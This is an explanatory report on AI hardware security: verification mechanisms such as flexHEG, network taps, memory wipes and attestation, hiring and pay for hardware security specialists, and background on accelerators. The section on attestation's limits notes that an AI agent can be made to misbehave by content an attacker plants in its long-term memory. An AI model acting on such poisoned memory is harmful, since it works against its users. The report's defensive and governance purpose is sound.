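Some hardware security modules already have enclosures like these. In April 2025, only four products had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers did break an older IBM model. AI accelerators are larger and give off far more heat, which is hard to remove from a sealed case.

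Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. By their own estimates, hardware built into the accelerator will take much longer:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Add the mechanism to all leading chip designs | 1–4 years |
| Wait until older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI | 2.7–3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7–7.9 years |

If chip makers started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster. A good candidate is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to other servers, because buyers can already replace it with another manufacturer's. But an owner could detach an added part more easily, so it would need a sealed case too.

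### Watching the network instead

Some researchers want to avoid relying on the accelerator at all. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world:

1. The device intercepts all traffic in both directions. It evens out the timing and overwrites the parts of each message's header that could hide a secret signal.
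2. It hashes the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes. The data center's owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner sends this data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that it matches what the owner declared. The inspector never sees the data itself.

Neither side has to trust a chip that the other side built. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. To generate the random numbers for the headers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

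The inspector has to check only a sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching the owner. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Repeated inspections also help. *Fides*, an open-source simulation, hides one training step among ordinary inference. A single round of checks has about a 46% chance of catching it, but ten rounds have more than a 99.7% chance. These results come from simulated activity, not real GPUs.

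Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device yet, but they expect one to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Their design depends on guards and inspections to ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building. It stops people from taking the results of secret work out of the data center, but not from doing the work there. An AI company that wanted to use a secret model on the same machines might not need to take anything out.

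Repeating the work is difficult too, because AI models running on GPUs don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice. If the inspector has to tolerate small differences, the owner can hide data in them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checks on inference would substantially slow secret training only if they met at least one of these conditions:

- They account for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
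- They wipe the machines' memory every few minutes.
- They reduce the room for hidden data to less than 0.01% of the output's capacity.

No prototype known to the post's author met any of these conditions.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines network taps with repeated computation in a similar way. The proposed system never sends confidential data outside the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and in principle needs only off-the-shelf parts. Taps on the links between accelerators would reveal more about the work, but they would have to handle far more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter divides it.

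Similar checks could work for training. The developer would regularly save a copy of the partly trained model and give the inspector its hash. The inspector could then pick two copies and have a trusted cluster repeat the training between them. A mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. According to *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training*, earlier systems of this kind handled only inference or light retraining, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. The paper's goal is a proof that adds less than 10% to the cost of training, which is probably about as much as a developer would accept.

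### Which mechanisms are ready?

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms. These are the ones that bear most directly on what a chip computes:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing records; rough monitoring of power use; software that distinguishes training from other work, if the operator cooperates; on-site inspections |
| Needs engineering but no new research | The same software, made hard to fool; attestation based on commercial TEEs; limits on cluster size using outside network equipment |
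| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters; attestation that withstands a hostile state; proof of training; flexHEG; licenses and off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed their approval; limits on networking built into the chip |

The mechanisms usable now mostly depend on an honest operator. Classification software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interface can access them. Such tools could help a national regulator deal with ordinary companies, but a treaty between rivals would need the mechanisms in the lower half of the table.

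The taxonomy doesn't rate Cankaya and colleagues' network device, which came out the same month. The device would probably be rated as needing engineering, though the repeated computation it depends on still needs research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is fairly optimistic about this route and suggests that inspectors could verify work in data centers within a few years, given a serious effort to build simple verification hardware and a data center that both sides trust.

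### Prototypes and test sites

The hardware that researchers have built is much more modest. The flexHEG team first built a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. A later prototype measured a chip's power use in fine detail.

Amodo Design, a British engineering company, has published some of the most concrete results. Its *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove that a machine has erased everything it was storing. Anyone training a model in secret has to store the half-finished model somewhere, so regular wipes would destroy their progress.

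The inspector sends the machine a starting value, from which it calculates enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had kept a secret file in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing number. Amodo allowed 1 millisecond, in which its test processor could calculate:

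40.9 million hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

The team therefore designed the calculation so that replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. From tests on a server with H200 GPUs, Amodo estimated that wiping the memory of one tray in an NVIDIA GB200 rack would take 43 minutes. This figure corrects the first version of the analysis, which left out part of the security requirement. Wiping the tray's disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the drive tested slowed from an advertised 4,000 MB per second to about 170. The method works, but it is still far too slow to wipe a tray every few minutes.

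Lucid Computing is preparing a broader test with a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company will add verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each while they do their normal work. The equipment is supposed to show where the servers are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will then try to defeat it, without showing Lucid the test plan in advance, and the results will become public even if they are bad. The project has 18 months to meet these targets:

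- Estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%.
- Detect an unauthorized move of the GPUs.
- Detect network traffic above the approved limit.
- Fix all the serious vulnerabilities that the testers find.

Lucid has announced a plan but no results, and it says the system won't be good enough for a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale the system from 16 GPUs to 100,000. Even the 10% target would be too loose on its own at that scale, because it could hide the work of 10,000 chips, over three times the 2,900 in the earlier example. The other measurements would have to detect any work the power readings missed.

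The independent testing may be Lucid's most useful contribution. Lucid reports that a progress review by Amodo found several parts of the work behind schedule, including the security of the computers that repeat the calculations and the physical security of the site. Attempts to defeat the repeated calculations hadn't begun. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which discusses a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, gives a more hopeful estimate of one to two years for the necessary monitoring technology. That seems possible for a working demonstration, but not for equipment that rival governments have tested and installed in all their large data centers.

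### Objections and replies

The most common political objection is that a state could abuse these controls. A government that issued the licenses could switch off another country's AI industry during a dispute. Petrie and colleagues reply that each chip could be designed to accept new rules only if a set number of authorized parties had signed them. The owner could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. The device wouldn't send anything out without the owner's permission, and owners could build its firmware themselves from public source code.

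These safeguards would help, but somebody still has to decide which governments get a signature. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power, and American companies dominate the supply of chips. A country that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to buy chips with an off-switch. Mechanisms that only keep records are much easier to accept.

Security specialists might object that the controls create a new point of attack. A stolen signing key or a flaw in the guarantee processor could disable a huge number of accelerators at once, which is another reason a mechanism that can't stop the chip is safer. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, checking randomly chosen chips against it, and using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that decide by majority vote. They admit that more suppliers may also raise the chance that one of them sabotages the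 chip.

Companies have already bought millions of chips. Network devices and replacement parts can cover those in known data centers, and older chips gradually become less important. But none of these mechanisms can monitor a chip that its owner has hidden. Supporters of Plan A estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million hidden, about five times as many as the example needed to reach the EU's threshold in 100 days.

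Cost is easier to deal with. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leadership. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that the same hardware would protect trade secrets and make customers more willing to use AI, which could offset part of its cost. They want a public research program to develop it, since no single company has much reason to pay for hardware to verify a treaty that doesn't exist yet.

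Better algorithms could undermine all mechanisms that count computation, because developers need less of it each year to train an equally capable model. They can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Training no longer has to happen in one place either, since startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small by today's standards, but if the method can eventually match large clusters, inspectors will find it much harder to locate the chips they need to check.

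## Who is hiring for these skills, and where are they scarce?

AI developers, chip designers and cloud companies all advertised for hardware security specialists in 2026, and the AI developers offered by far the highest salaries. It's much harder to say whether the skills are scarce. Senior people who understand both chips and large data centers are probably hard to find, but no public study seems to estimate how many there are or how many more the industry needs.

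### AI developers

An AI developer that rents virtual machines from a big cloud provider can leave most of the firmware to the provider. Anthropic is moving some of its work to its own buildings, space in other companies' data centers, and partners' sites. In its job posting for an *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security*, the company says it is taking on "the security responsibilities that cloud providers used to abstract away."

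The manager will lead engineers who study firmware, harden operating systems and check attestations, and will recommend whether Anthropic should use a new provider's machines. The company wants the manager to accept "bounded risk" in these recommendations instead of insisting on perfection. Rejecting every server with a firmware weakness would leave the company with very few servers.

Anthropic's platform hardware security engineer works mostly on the machines themselves. The engineer builds secure boot and must also "conduct firmware vulnerability assessments and penetration testing," which means attacking the company's own firmware to find weaknesses before an outside attacker does.

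Another job, Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration*, involves writing the software that reads attestations and determines which machines may run a model. The engineer also has to prove that debugging features are off and check that the accelerators are connected the way the operator claims. That last check fills a gap, because Yin and Wang found that customers can't verify where a shared server's NVLink switches send their traffic.

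OpenAI has a team for the same purpose. It advertised for a *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* to "validate delivered hardware and firmware against vendor claims" and keep watching for changes afterwards. The engineer has to hold servers from several providers to one standard without slowing down their installation.

Other OpenAI jobs involve work closer to the chip. The *Hardware Platform Security Architect* will "co-architect secure silicon" with the company's chip designers and the factories that make and test the chips. The architect will also deploy existing technologies such as AMD's confidential virtual machines and Amazon's Nitro enclaves.

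### Chip designers and their suppliers

Companies that design chips do much of their security work before the chip exists. The person hired for NVIDIA's *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU* role will "develop tests that run on the GPU architectural model to verify security features." The model is a software simulation of the planned chip. If a test reveals a hole in the firewall around protected memory, the designers can still fix it in the design. After manufacture, they may have to leave it until the next generation of the chip.

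Smaller chip companies need security specialists because their customers demand security. The startup Neurophos writes in its vacancy for a *Principal Platform Security Architect*, "Hyperscale customers will not deploy an accelerator they cannot verify." (Hyperscale customers operate the largest data centers.) The architect is responsible for the root of trust, secure and measured boot, attestation and signed updates. In June 2026, Cerebras advertised for a *Hardware / Low Level Security Engineer* in the United States or Canada.

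Companies that license finished security blocks to chip designers are hiring too, and one engineer's work there may end up in many companies' chips. Arm's *Security IP Verification Engineer* (2026) is a post in Austin, Texas, testing these blocks, including roots of trust, secure boot and key management.

### Cloud providers and server makers

Google designs its own accelerators and runs the data centers that house them, so its specialists can follow a security feature from the design to the server. In Google's listing for a *Senior Manager, Root of Trust Security*, the manager is responsible for tests before and after a chip is manufactured. The manager will also "influence, contribute to, and collaborate on" open projects such as Caliptra and OpenTitan.

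Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, is in a similar position. In 2025 it advertised for a *Sr System Development Engineer, Infrastructure Security, Annapurna Labs* to work on the systems around its Trainium and Inferentia accelerators, with duties that included "defining the security requirements and threat models." Trainium has depended on the surrounding server for its isolation, so this engineer may do as much to protect model weights as the people who design the chip.

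Server makers clearly need firmware specialists after years of serious flaws in their management controllers, but they may not hire enough of them. A speaker at a 2024 NIST workshop argued that mid-size chip and system companies recognize their security problems but lack both the expertise and "sufficient economic motivation" to fix them, citing NXP, Cisco and Nokia as examples. The presentation was about turning security research into products, so the speaker had some reason to emphasize unmet need, but the slow arrival of firmware patches fits the argument.

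### Confidential computing startups

Startups that sell confidential inference mostly buy their chips, so they have little use for chip designers. They need people who can set up attestation properly, audit what runs inside the TEE and reduce the slowdown it causes. Phala's breach involved a server in developer mode, and NEAR AI's involved a missing password. A careful systems engineer might have prevented either one.

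These companies have some influence on the field. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues acknowledges the chief executives of Tinfoil, a confidential inference startup, and ZeroRISC, which builds on the OpenTitan design. It is unclear how many hardware specialists such companies employ. They probably employ few, since their products rely heavily on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

### Verification companies and nonprofits

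A few small organizations build equipment that would let outsiders check how someone uses AI chips. Amodo Design, the British company behind the memory-wiping tests, is among the most active recruiters. Its *Field Specialist, AI Hardware Security and Verification* would "translate AI risk scenarios into engineering work plans," according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The specialist would also work with policymakers and funders and help build a team. Amodo also has an open application, *AI Verification*, for "a wide range of roles."

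The startup TamperSec makes sealed enclosures for AI hardware. In an older job advertisement, it sought an electronic engineer to design sensor layers, networks of fine conductive traces, and shielding. Drilling through such an enclosure should break a trace, and the electronics can then react. TamperSec wants its enclosures to protect model weights and the mechanisms that might one day enforce rules on a chip, so the engineer's work would serve both secrecy and verification.

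Lucid Computing, which is preparing the test with 16 GPUs, does related work. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force lists six team members, including the head of its machine security group, and has advertised for technical staff in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Governments and policy institutes

Policy institutes hire hardware specialists to work out whether a proposed rule is technically possible. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career guide from a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, describes the usual duties as studying possible mechanisms, interviewing experts, writing briefs and advising other researchers. It names CSET, CNAS and RAND among the employers. In late 2026, RAND was looking for a senior research lead for its AI security work. The guide also suggests that specialists can stay in industry and help by answering policy researchers' questions.

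Government demand is harder to judge. When 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, it wasn't clear that the US government would hire AI hardware experts directly. The Chip Security Act could change this if it passes, because the Commerce Department will need someone to tell it which mechanisms a smuggler could defeat. However, the department may prefer to pay a contractor or a national laboratory for this work.

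A good engineer may not qualify for a government job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, notes that public institutions may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a policy degree. Many policy jobs also require people to be based in Washington or Brussels.

### What the jobs pay

These are the salaries employers advertised. The figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic's hardware engineer role come from the employers' own pages, and the others come from copies of the job ads on job boards.

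| Post | Date | Experience | Location | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, platform hardware security engineer | Still listed in late 2026 | 8+ years preferred | San Francisco, New York or Seattle | $405,000 |
| Anthropic, platform integration engineer | Undated | No minimum given | Not given | $405,000 |
| Anthropic, hardware platform security manager | Undated | 10+ years, and 5+ managing people | San Francisco or Seattle | $485,000–$625,000 |
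| OpenAI, security engineer for its own hardware | Second half of 2026 | 7+ years, or equivalent achievements | San Francisco | $230,000–$385,000 |
| OpenAI, host assurance engineer | Undated | No minimum given | San Francisco or Seattle | $266,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, hardware platform security architect | Undated | 10+ years | Remote in the US | $293,000–$490,000 |
| NVIDIA, GPU security architect, level 3 | August 2026 | 3–5 years | Santa Clara | $152,000–$241,500 |
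| NVIDIA, GPU security architect, level 4 | August 2026 | 3–5 years | Santa Clara | $184,000–$287,500 |
| Google, hardware security engineer | April 2026 | 5 years | San Jose | $174,000–$252,000 |
| Google, silicon software security manager | September 2026 | 8 years, and 3 leading teams | Mountain View | $207,000–$300,000 |
| Amodo, verification specialist | June 2026 | No minimum given | Sheffield or London | About €60,000 |

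Google's figures come from *Senior Software Engineer, Hardware Security* (2026) and *Security Engineering Manager, Silicon Software* (2026). The manager's job may not involve AI chips, so it's useful mainly as a comparison. Amodo's figure comes from a job board's copy of *Field Specialist*, which shows euros even though the job is in Britain, so it may be approximate.

Equity makes these salaries hard to compare. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google all advertise shares on top of base salary without saying how many. Anthropic's advertisements mention a scheme that matches equity donations, which implies that staff receive equity too. The middle of NVIDIA's higher range is $235,750, or $169,250 a year less than Anthropic's engineers earn. Over four years, the difference comes to:

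4 × $169,250 = $677,000

If NVIDIA's stock grant were worth $677,000 more than Anthropic's over that time, the two jobs would pay the same. AI share prices have moved enough in recent years that a gap of that size could open in either company's favor. Candidates should ask how large the grant is, how long it takes to vest in full, and when they can sell the shares.

### Why developers' own chips create work

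In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an inference accelerator. According to OpenAI (2026), the first machines were due to enter service by the end of the year, with several more generations to follow. Broadcom turns OpenAI's design into a chip that a factory can make, and Celestica provides the boards and racks.

A company that buys an NVIDIA GPU gets a finished security system with it, from the identity key to the reference measurements. For its own chip, OpenAI has to arrange all of this with its partners. The advertisement for OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* gives a good idea of how much there is to do:

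| Stage in the chip's life | Security work |
|---|---|
| Design | Decide which attacks matter; specify the root of trust and secure boot |
| Manufacture | Give each device its identity and keys; sign firmware; lock the debugging ports |
| Installation | Enroll the device and check its attestation |
| Use | Deliver firmware updates, block returns to old versions, investigate incidents |
| Repair and disposal | Make sure that no keys or data leave with the part |

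At each step, the engineer has to produce evidence that can support a decision to launch. For example, if a contract manufacturer leaves a debugging port open on one batch of boards, OpenAI needs a test that finds it before those boards hold any model weights.

The Jalapeño chip took nine months from first design to tapeout, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. That schedule leaves little time to add security, so a company that plans several generations at this pace needs security architects on its permanent staff.

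Using several kinds of chips also creates work, even for companies that buy them. Anthropic uses chips from three suppliers, and OpenAI is adding Jalapeño and 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems to its NVIDIA GPUs. Each type of machine has its own firmware, attestation format and weaknesses, and its own vendor to ask for fixes. The work grows with the number of designs more than the number of chips, because software that can verify one H100 can verify 100,000 of them.

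Shared designs and standards such as Caliptra and SPDM limit this growth by letting engineers reuse their work across chips. Companies can also buy expertise instead of hiring for it. Neurophos is paying a supplier to build its root of trust and will have its own architect supervise the contract. OpenAI can draw on Broadcom, which the speaker at the NIST workshop named among the chip companies with large teams of security experts. A developer with its own chip may therefore need only a few senior people to set the requirements and check the results.

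### Is there really a shortage?

A vacancy shows that an employer is willing to pay for these skills, but they are scarce only if employers can't fill such jobs at a reasonable salary. Signs of scarcity would include jobs that stay open for a long time, higher pay than for comparable engineers, a need for unusual seniority, and workforce studies that find a shortage.

Even the demand is easy to overstate. Job boards copy each other's listings, so one opening can look like several. OpenAI's *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* post shares much of its wording with the architect's post, and the two may advertise the same opening. NVIDIA states that its advertisement is "for an existing vacancy," which is useful to know because some companies advertise just to collect applications. The job board that carried it listed 2,396 open NVIDIA jobs in total.

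Anthropic's hardware engineer post was still on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board in late 2026, apparently months after the company's own page had marked it as new. Amodo's specialist post was on the same board about four months after it appeared. The companies may not have found the right person, they may have wanted to hire several people, or the listings may be out of date. None of the employers publishes how long it takes to fill a post or how many qualified people apply.

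**Pay.** Anthropic's $405,000 is 41% more than the top of NVIDIA's higher range, for skills that overlap a good deal. The gap mostly reflects how well AI developers pay. Measuring a premium for hardware security would require a comparison with other engineering jobs of the same seniority at the same company. In a rough comparison using OpenAI's advertisements, the engineer who secures the company's own chips can earn up to $385,000, less than the $445,000 maximum for the host assurance engineer, whose job is closer to ordinary software.

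Base salaries may be a poor measure of how scarce these skills are. NVIDIA ties its salary ranges to job levels and considers the pay of employees in similar positions. A company with such a system can't easily raise the salary for one rare specialty, so it may instead offer more equity or a signing bonus, which job advertisements don't show.

The evidence for scarcity is better for senior engineers. Most hardware posts at Anthropic and OpenAI call for seven to ten years of experience or more, while NVIDIA asks for three to five. AI developers seem to want people who can work independently from the first day. Anthropic tells candidates for the manager's job to expect "a scope that is broader than the headcount," and the manager will also coordinate contractors and vendors' engineers. NVIDIA has an established GPU security team that less experienced engineers can learn from.

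Some employers have relaxed their requirements. For its hardware security post, Google asks for five years of building security or privacy software, and one example it gives is identity and access management, which isn't hardware work. For its host assurance post, OpenAI asks for deep knowledge of just one area from a list that includes secure boot, cryptography and machine identity. Perhaps these companies couldn't find enough hardware specialists, or the jobs don't need them. Either way, a good security engineer from a neighboring field has a chance at these jobs.

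**Workforce studies.** In January 2026, people from industry, universities and government met at a hardware security workshop run by NIST. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists workforce development among the five priorities they agreed on, alongside common standards, traceability of parts, supply chain security and better testing. NIST (2026) also included workforce education in its hardware security programs in a presentation that spring. People who know the field evidently think it needs more trained staff. But NIST's announcement doesn't estimate the size of the gap, and participants in a hardware security workshop were likely to favor training more people in their field.

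Studies of the whole chip industry don't help much. The analysis in the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* estimates that the US industry will need about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, more than 104,000 of them engineers. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) deliberately limit *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* to the people who run chip factories, so it doesn't measure how many people can design a root of trust.

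The evidence from AI safety is closer to the subject but still too broad. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. Information security includes everything from protecting office laptops to protecting cloud accounts. The board also selects jobs for their expected impact, so its posts aren't a fair sample of what AI companies need.

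The same review found very few programs that train people for AI security, although it expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Assurance Programme* describes one of the few programs specifically about hardware, a six-day course for 20 people in Cambridge, England. Participants worked on tamper-evident enclosures, attestation and ways to verify inference. They received £1,500 each and could apply for up to $10,000 to continue their projects. The course is a good introduction for someone who is already an engineer, but it can't provide the ten years of experience that AI developers are asking for.

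Future demand could be much higher if AI companies adopt SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would add a lot of hardware security work at each company, but it includes no estimate of how many people this would take. A hundred people already contribute to the draft's technical side, including engineers from AI companies and data centers, but most have other jobs.

SL5 would also shrink the pool of candidates. Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels could enter the protected areas without an escort. They would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, have their references interviewed, repeat the screening every 13 months, and accept restrictions on their next job. The draft leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. OpenAI already warns applicants for its hardware post that US export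 control law may require them to have a certain legal status.

AI could reduce the need for people with these skills. OpenAI used its own models to speed up Jalapeño's design, and AI models found the 18-year-old UEFI flaw that human reviewers had missed. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the value of new security training depends on how models such as Anthropic's Mythos change the work. Routine firmware review is probably the most exposed to automation. But a model can't yet inspect a rack in person, and a company will want someone it can hold responsible for a go/no-go decision.

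Demand is growing, and a shortage of senior specialists at AI developers is likely but unproven. There's no good evidence of a shortage of junior people. A shortage may also hurt employers other than those that advertise the most. AI developers can hire specialists away from chip and server makers, which doesn't add anyone to the field. A verification company that pays around €60,000 can hardly compete with $405,000, so it has to find people who care about the work for its own sake.

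### Which combinations look rarest?

Employers seldom ask for one skill alone. The vacancies and research plans suggest four combinations that few people are likely to have.

The best documented need is for people who combine silicon security with experience of whole data center systems. Neurophos wants someone who has shipped roots of trust and secure boot "on real silicon," can talk fluently with both firmware engineers and chip logic designers, and knows the rules for data centers. OpenAI's architect role requires at least ten years' experience in hardware security or in designing hardware and software together, as well as experience deploying secure hardware at scale. Few people get experience of both chips and data centers, because securing chips and running large fleets of servers are usually separate jobs.

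Someone who also knows accelerator architecture would be even rarer. OpenAI lists familiarity with low-precision arithmetic and with chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once as "nice to have," though both are central to AI accelerators. Either OpenAI doesn't expect to find the full combination or it thinks a security architect can learn the rest on the job, so a lack of AI experience shouldn't deter a specialist.

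Judging by the roles at Anthropic and OpenAI, the most immediate demand is for engineers who combine attestation with large-scale software engineering. Plenty of engineers can run a reliable service, and quite a few understand measured boot, but Anthropic's platform integration engineer has to do both, and also read vendors' documents critically enough to notice where the hardware doesn't meet its specification.

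The rarest combination of skills is probably tamper resistance and governance protocols, but very few jobs require both. Few products have the top FIPS 140 rating, so few engineers can have built a sealed device of that quality. Fewer still will have thought about what an inspector from a rival country would accept as proof. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a research plan with separate projects for a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of a computation, and automatic checks of the rules, and someone has to make these fit together. The collection in which Ammann and Dalrymple published their proposal for hardware verification includes an appeal for people to build such projects.

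Policy institutes need people who combine hardware knowledge with an understanding of how governments work. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours counted the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time people working on the governance of AI computing with a focus on extreme risks, plus 3 to 12 who forecast AI progress from hardware trends. The field has since grown, so these numbers are out of date. Researchers told 80,000 Hours that hardware expertise was badly needed, but it was unclear whether the field needed many more experts or only a few.

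The field is small, and according to the guide, nobody working to reduce extreme risks was an expert on certain aspects of AI hardware, so even one specialist could be very valuable. The second or third person with the same specialty might struggle to find a job, though. Anyone aiming for one of the rarer combinations of skills should check that an employer or funder wants it before spending years learning the half they lack.

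## What carries over from earlier hardware security work, and what has to be learned?

Most security methods carry over to AI hardware, because keys, measurements and signatures work the same way on an AI server as on a phone or a bank's server. Newcomers mainly have to learn how accelerators compute and exchange data, and what a security feature costs when a company runs a hundred thousand accelerators.

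### Five starting points

| Background | First task on AI hardware | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud enclave engineer | Reviewing or building a service that releases weights only to attested machines | Attestation, key release, distrust of the host | The GPU's own chain of evidence; the effect of encryption on inference |
| Firmware or BMC engineer | Secure boot and admission checks for AI servers | Nearly everything about boot code, updates and downgrades | Closed accelerator firmware; checks across a huge fleet |
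| Side-channel researcher | Measuring what a confidential inference service leaks | Experimental design and statistics | How inference software groups requests and stores its cache |
| Smart-card or security-module designer | Protecting a chip's location key, or sealing an accelerator | Fault injection, key erasure, treating the owner as the attacker | Heat, size and very fast links; what an inspector needs to know |
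| Chip verification engineer | Testing an accelerator's memory isolation in simulation, before manufacture | Simulation, test coverage, formal methods | Thinking like an attacker; what happens outside the chip |

Firmware engineers probably have the least to learn. The minimum requirements for Anthropic's platform hardware security engineer role include secure boot, firmware security and low-level programming, while experience with AI infrastructure is only a preferred qualification.

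Side-channel researchers can start with the main processor, which they already know. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the Trail of Bits audit of Meta's private AI service, examines the software that splits a message into tokens. The software looks up each token in a table in a predictable way, so a host that could see which parts of memory the lookup touched might work out the words. The auditors didn't try the attack, and Meta left the problem unresolved. Studying leaks from the GPU requires more knowledge of inference. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *$91,000 in Grants* announces $45,500 for two Durham University researchers to study whether timing or power measurements of the KV cache reveal a prompt's length or contents.

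Enclave engineers already know how to validate chains of attestation, which many companies find difficult. In a 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders cited by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, 85% named it as a challenge. But AI exposes a limit of attestation. At the group's 2026 summit, Intel's Raghu Yeluri pointed out that an AI agent can run exactly the right code and still misbehave because an attacker has planted something in its long-term memory.

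Smart-card designers are used to attackers who own the device, so their experience is valuable for verification. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that purely cryptographic checks still require far too much computation for AI, and that cheap tampering can undermine any monitoring that isn't anchored in hardware. The engineering is very different, though. A payment card uses almost no power, while the GPUs in one of Asad and Grunseid's training tests drew 960 watts each, and a sealed case has to let that heat out. Few employers currently advertise for this skill.

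Chip verification engineers usually show that a design does what its specification requires. For security, they also have to show that it never does certain things, such as returning protected memory to the host through an overlooked register. Gu and colleagues could only scan the H100's registers from outside, after manufacture. An engineer with the design files could check every path while the design could still be changed. OpenAI's hardware architect works directly with the company's verification team, and Anthropic lists formal verification as a useful background.

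### How a model is split across accelerators

Large models need several GPUs, and engineers can divide the work in different ways:

| Method | What each GPU holds | What crosses the links during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
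| Expert parallelism | Some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts | Tokens on their way to and from the experts |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Very little |

Tensor parallelism produces the most traffic. Suppose a layer has to calculate 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, where 3 and 4 are weights. One GPU holds the 3 and calculates 1 × 3 = 3, and another holds the 4 and calculates 2 × 4 = 8. They must exchange these results and add them to get 11. A real model does this with thousands of numbers at a time, at every layer. In confidential mode on Blackwell, the GPUs encrypt every exchange.

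The choice of parallelism method can therefore matter as much as the encryption. Asad and Grunseid ran one model with tensor parallelism in its attention layers, which relate each token to the others. As prompts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, the loss from confidential mode rose from 9.0% to 14.5%. With another model that did not use tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The models and the number of GPUs differed, so the opposite trends are more informative than the exact figures.

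A security engineer who understands this can suggest a different split instead of asking for weaker protection. The split also determines what someone tapping the links would get. During inference, the weights mostly stay in place, and the links carry intermediate results derived from customers' prompts.

### Why fast memory is hard to encrypt

To produce a token, a GPU has to read all the weights that the token uses. A B200 reads its memory at about 8 TB per second, so for a model with 140 GB of weights, each step takes at least:

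140 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds

When there are few simultaneous requests, the GPU spends most of this time waiting for memory, so anything that slows the memory slows the answer by about as much.

Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core in their server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second. Keeping up with the GPU's memory would take about 576 such cores. The GPU therefore needs dedicated encryption circuits next to its memory, which take up space and power that could otherwise go to computing.

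Detecting changes uses more memory bandwidth, because the chip also has to fetch a tag with the data. If every 64 bytes needed an 8-byte tag, the GPU would read 12.5% more data, and the step would take 19.7 milliseconds. Someone used to main processors, where memory encryption is routine, might easily underestimate this slowdown.

### How work reaches the chip

A program doesn't hand its instructions to the GPU directly. Roughly, this is what happens:

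1. The program asks CUDA to run a kernel.
2. NVIDIA's driver writes the commands into a buffer and puts the buffer's address in a queue.
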